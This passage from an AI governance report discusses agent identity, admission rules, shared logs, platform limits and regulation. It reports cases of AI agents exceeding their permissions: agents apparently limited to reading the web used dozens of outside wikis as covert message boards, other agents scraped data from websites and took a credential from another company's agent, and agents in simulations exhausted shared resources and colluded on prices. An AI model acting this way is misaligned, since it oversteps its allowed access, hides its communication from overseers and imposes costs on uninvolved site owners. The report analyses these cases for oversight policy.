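A verifiable identity lets others check which organisation is responsible for an agent. The agent's operator has to issue the credential, and the marketplace or website has to check it. According to the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare verifies requests from signed agents. These products show that signing works technically but not that it reduces harm, since an agent whose operator doesn't sign its requests stays anonymous. The credential also has to identify the responsible organisation, because many agents exist only briefly and none can pay a fine.

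One operator can create many identities. Suppose ten real buyers each give a seller two stars, and the seller then invents forty buyers who each give it five. The average rises from 2 to

(10 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 50 = 4.4.

Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. Someone would then have to verify that each holder is a distinct person, which creates its own privacy risk.

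Admission rules are the conditions for joining a shared environment. The marketplace or the participants write them, and they apply to every participant. They can require joint tests, define terms such as "delivery", and limit how much of a shared resource each agent may use. Such limits have to bind everyone, because a company that restrains only its own agents loses out to those that don't. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. These simulations are better evidence that agents need common rules than that admission rules work.

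In a shared log, each participant signs a record of what its own agents did, and the shared environment joins these records through a common identity system. If the buyer and the supplier later disagree about the price, the records show what each side committed to at the time. A participant can still sign a false record or leave things out. Shared logs also need someone to maintain them, and nobody is responsible for this on the open internet. The case for shared logs rests mainly on reasoning about their design.

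Limits imposed by a platform have more evidence behind them. A marketplace can delay transactions, ration a shared resource or pause trading when many agents suddenly act alike. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, outside enforcement reduced collusion far more than a written ban did. The problem itself is not confined to simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. (None of them used language models.)

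Reid and colleagues want platforms to hide the thresholds that trigger a pause, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But a seller can't contest a suspension if it doesn't know which rule its agent broke. A platform could publish the rule and keep only the exact threshold secret.

Incident reporting depends on the organisations that run agents to submit reports, and on a government or industry body to collect them. There is fairly strong evidence that voluntary reporting is inadequate. Public databases mostly record harms that are already public, according to Reid and colleagues, and companies have a reason to withhold the rest to protect their reputations.

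Suspension is the last resort. A website can block an agent and a marketplace can expel it, but only its operator, or a company that supplies its model or computing power, can stop it everywhere. Expulsion works only if identity checks prevent the agent from returning under a new name. OpenAI's Control Room shows that an operator can act quickly once someone decides to stop an agent, but an outsider who sees an agent doing damage still needs a way to reach that person.

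### Messages on other people's websites

In early September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits there, according to Fortune (2026). Days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Reuters) that agents had used other websites in the same way. One researcher counted at least 10 of these sites, another 18, and the group that had found the German wiki 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the number was above ten.

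The group that found the German wiki thinks OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and let them read the web but not post. If so, the boundary that failed was the read-only limit. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, partly because these agents had web access by design.

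Many of the sites were small, including personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. The wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July, which an owner could easily have taken for spam. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address, which was plainly abnormal but didn't show that the same agents were active elsewhere. Investigators could connect the sites only by comparing them, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites.

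A site owner who did notice the agents' activity would have struggled to work out whom to contact. Investigators traced some of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. That would have led an owner to Microsoft, which rents computers to many customers. OpenAI's own contact with owners was also patchy. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not been in touch. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, said OpenAI had contacted it, but only made that statement after Reuters had published its story, according to Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026).

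OpenAI did not explain why it had kept the activity quiet for months. It said a broader review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, and that it was working on a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The list of affected organisations kept growing. On October 1, Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics company Asymmetric Security had found OpenAI agents taking data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and September 20.

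DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up the agents' posts. Leitner argues that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind" the agents, and this seems right. OpenAI chose the tasks, benefited from the work and could have prevented the posts with less effort than dozens of strangers could. People who run openly editable wikis already expect to remove spam, but that work falls to them largely because spammers are hard to find. This reason does not apply to a developer that keeps proper records, because it can identify its own agents' posts.

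Paying for the clean-up would not be enough to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose 23 owners each lost five hours, worth $50 an hour. The total is

23 × 5 × $50 = $5,750,

which is trivial for a large AI company, while $250 is too little for any one owner to pursue. A duty to notify every affected owner would probably do more. It would force the developer to find out where its agents had posted, and it would tell owners what to remove and whom to call. The developer's cloud provider could help by passing on complaints and confirming that its customer had received them.

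### Binding rules and guidance

The Singapore companion report compares each of its ten principles with laws, standards and official guidance as of July 2026. The binding rules it cites come from the EU AI Act, and most apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is used for.

| Principle | Related duty in the EU AI Act | Guidance or standards work | Reach beyond one agent or one run |
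|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | None cited | Singapore, US, China | Permissions for each agent in a system |
| Traceable identity | Article 13, indirectly | Singapore, US, China | Can link one agent's actions over time |
| Auditability | Article 12: automatic logs | OECD, China | Logs cover a system's lifetime |
| Validated deployment | Article 60: real-world tests | Singapore, US, China | Mostly single systems |
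| Adversarial resilience | Article 15: cybersecurity | OECD, US, China | Mostly single systems |
| Multi-agent stability | None cited | Singapore, US, China, several cybersecurity agencies | Groups of agents |
| Runtime assurance | Articles 15 and 72: feedback loops, monitoring after release | Singapore, China | One system over time |
| Interruptibility | Article 14: ability to stop | Singapore, China | Mostly single systems |
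| Legibility | Articles 13 and 86: transparency, explanations | US, China | Mostly single systems |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Singapore, China | Mostly single systems |

The Act addresses activity across runs, but mainly one system at a time. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can log events automatically over its lifetime, and Article 15 covers systems whose outputs influence their own later operation. A provider could comply with both and still have no way to connect its agent's actions with those of another company's agent.

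Only guidance and preparatory work deal directly with groups of agents. National cybersecurity agencies have jointly warned of cascading failures among agents, and Singapore's model framework for agents notes that coordination between them can have unpredictable effects. A research report by a Chinese standards committee lists deadlock and the spread of hallucinations as risks. The US standards agency has asked for information on multi-agent threats and plans further reports. None of this is binding on companies. The Singapore companion report says in places that Singapore's framework and a Chinese one "mandate" certain measures, but both are guidance. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

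The Act's duties for high-risk systems probably did not cover the agents that posted on the wikis, because those duties mainly concern systems that companies sell or put into use. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice under which developers of the most capable general-purpose models keep assessing risks after release. Signing it helps developers show that they meet binding duties in the Act.

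China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and how it is deployed. Such a register would have helped the wiki owners only if the agents had identified themselves. Fortune reports that after the German wiki case, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI's handling of official questions showed that AI companies need mandatory requirements. The case for such requirements is strongest for notifying affected outsiders, since they can't negotiate a contract with a company they don't know is using their site.

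Even full compliance with the ten principles would leave a gap. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and explicitly excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. It also calls the governance of multi-agent systems a pressing challenge, and says methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who is liable are still at an early stage.

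### Sharing activity data between companies

Agents from different companies can together cause harm that neither company can detect from its own logs. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential from another company's agent. One company's logs might show only that an agent had published a file, and the other's only that an agent had logged in somewhere. Linking runs within either company would not have connected the two events.

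The wiki messages are a weaker argument for pooling data. The agents all seem to have belonged to OpenAI, so it should have been able to find them from its own records, and the messages were on public pages that volunteers could search. The case supports disclosure by one company more than sharing among several.

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing data between companies, because agents' messages and tool calls can reveal a customer's illness, debts or business plans. Companies can avoid much of this risk by sharing only limited details, such as the fingerprint of a stolen credential or the number of runs that contacted a suspicious address. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud in a similar way, by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But a harmful project split between two companies' models may leave no common credential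 or address. Finding it would then require sharing some of what customers wrote, and there is too little evidence that monitors can detect such projects accurately to justify sharing it.

Companies also worry about competitors, because activity data can reveal how many customers a company has, what they buy and how often its agents fail. Commercial sensitivity already complicates joint testing of proprietary agents, according to Cooperative AI Foundation work cited in the Singapore companion report. If large companies write the admission rules, an expensive monitoring requirement can also keep small companies out of a market.

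The antitrust objection is hardest to answer when the data include prices. Agents can learn to keep prices high by watching one another, so a detailed feed of rivals' current prices could cause the collusion it was meant to expose. Competitors that jointly decide to shut out an agent could also be accused of a boycott. Both risks are smaller if companies send their data to an independent monitor that returns only alerts, publishes its grounds for suspension and hears appeals. A marketplace can also act as the monitor, but it is a poor choice if it sells its own products there.

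Sharing a narrow set of security signals seems worthwhile now, but pooling customers' conversations does not. Companies have good reason to report stolen credentials voluntarily, because any of them could be the next victim. Sellers whose agents collude have no such reason to report it, since they benefit from the higher prices. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require participants to hand over monitoring data, so that a seller can't stay in the market while withholding the evidence.
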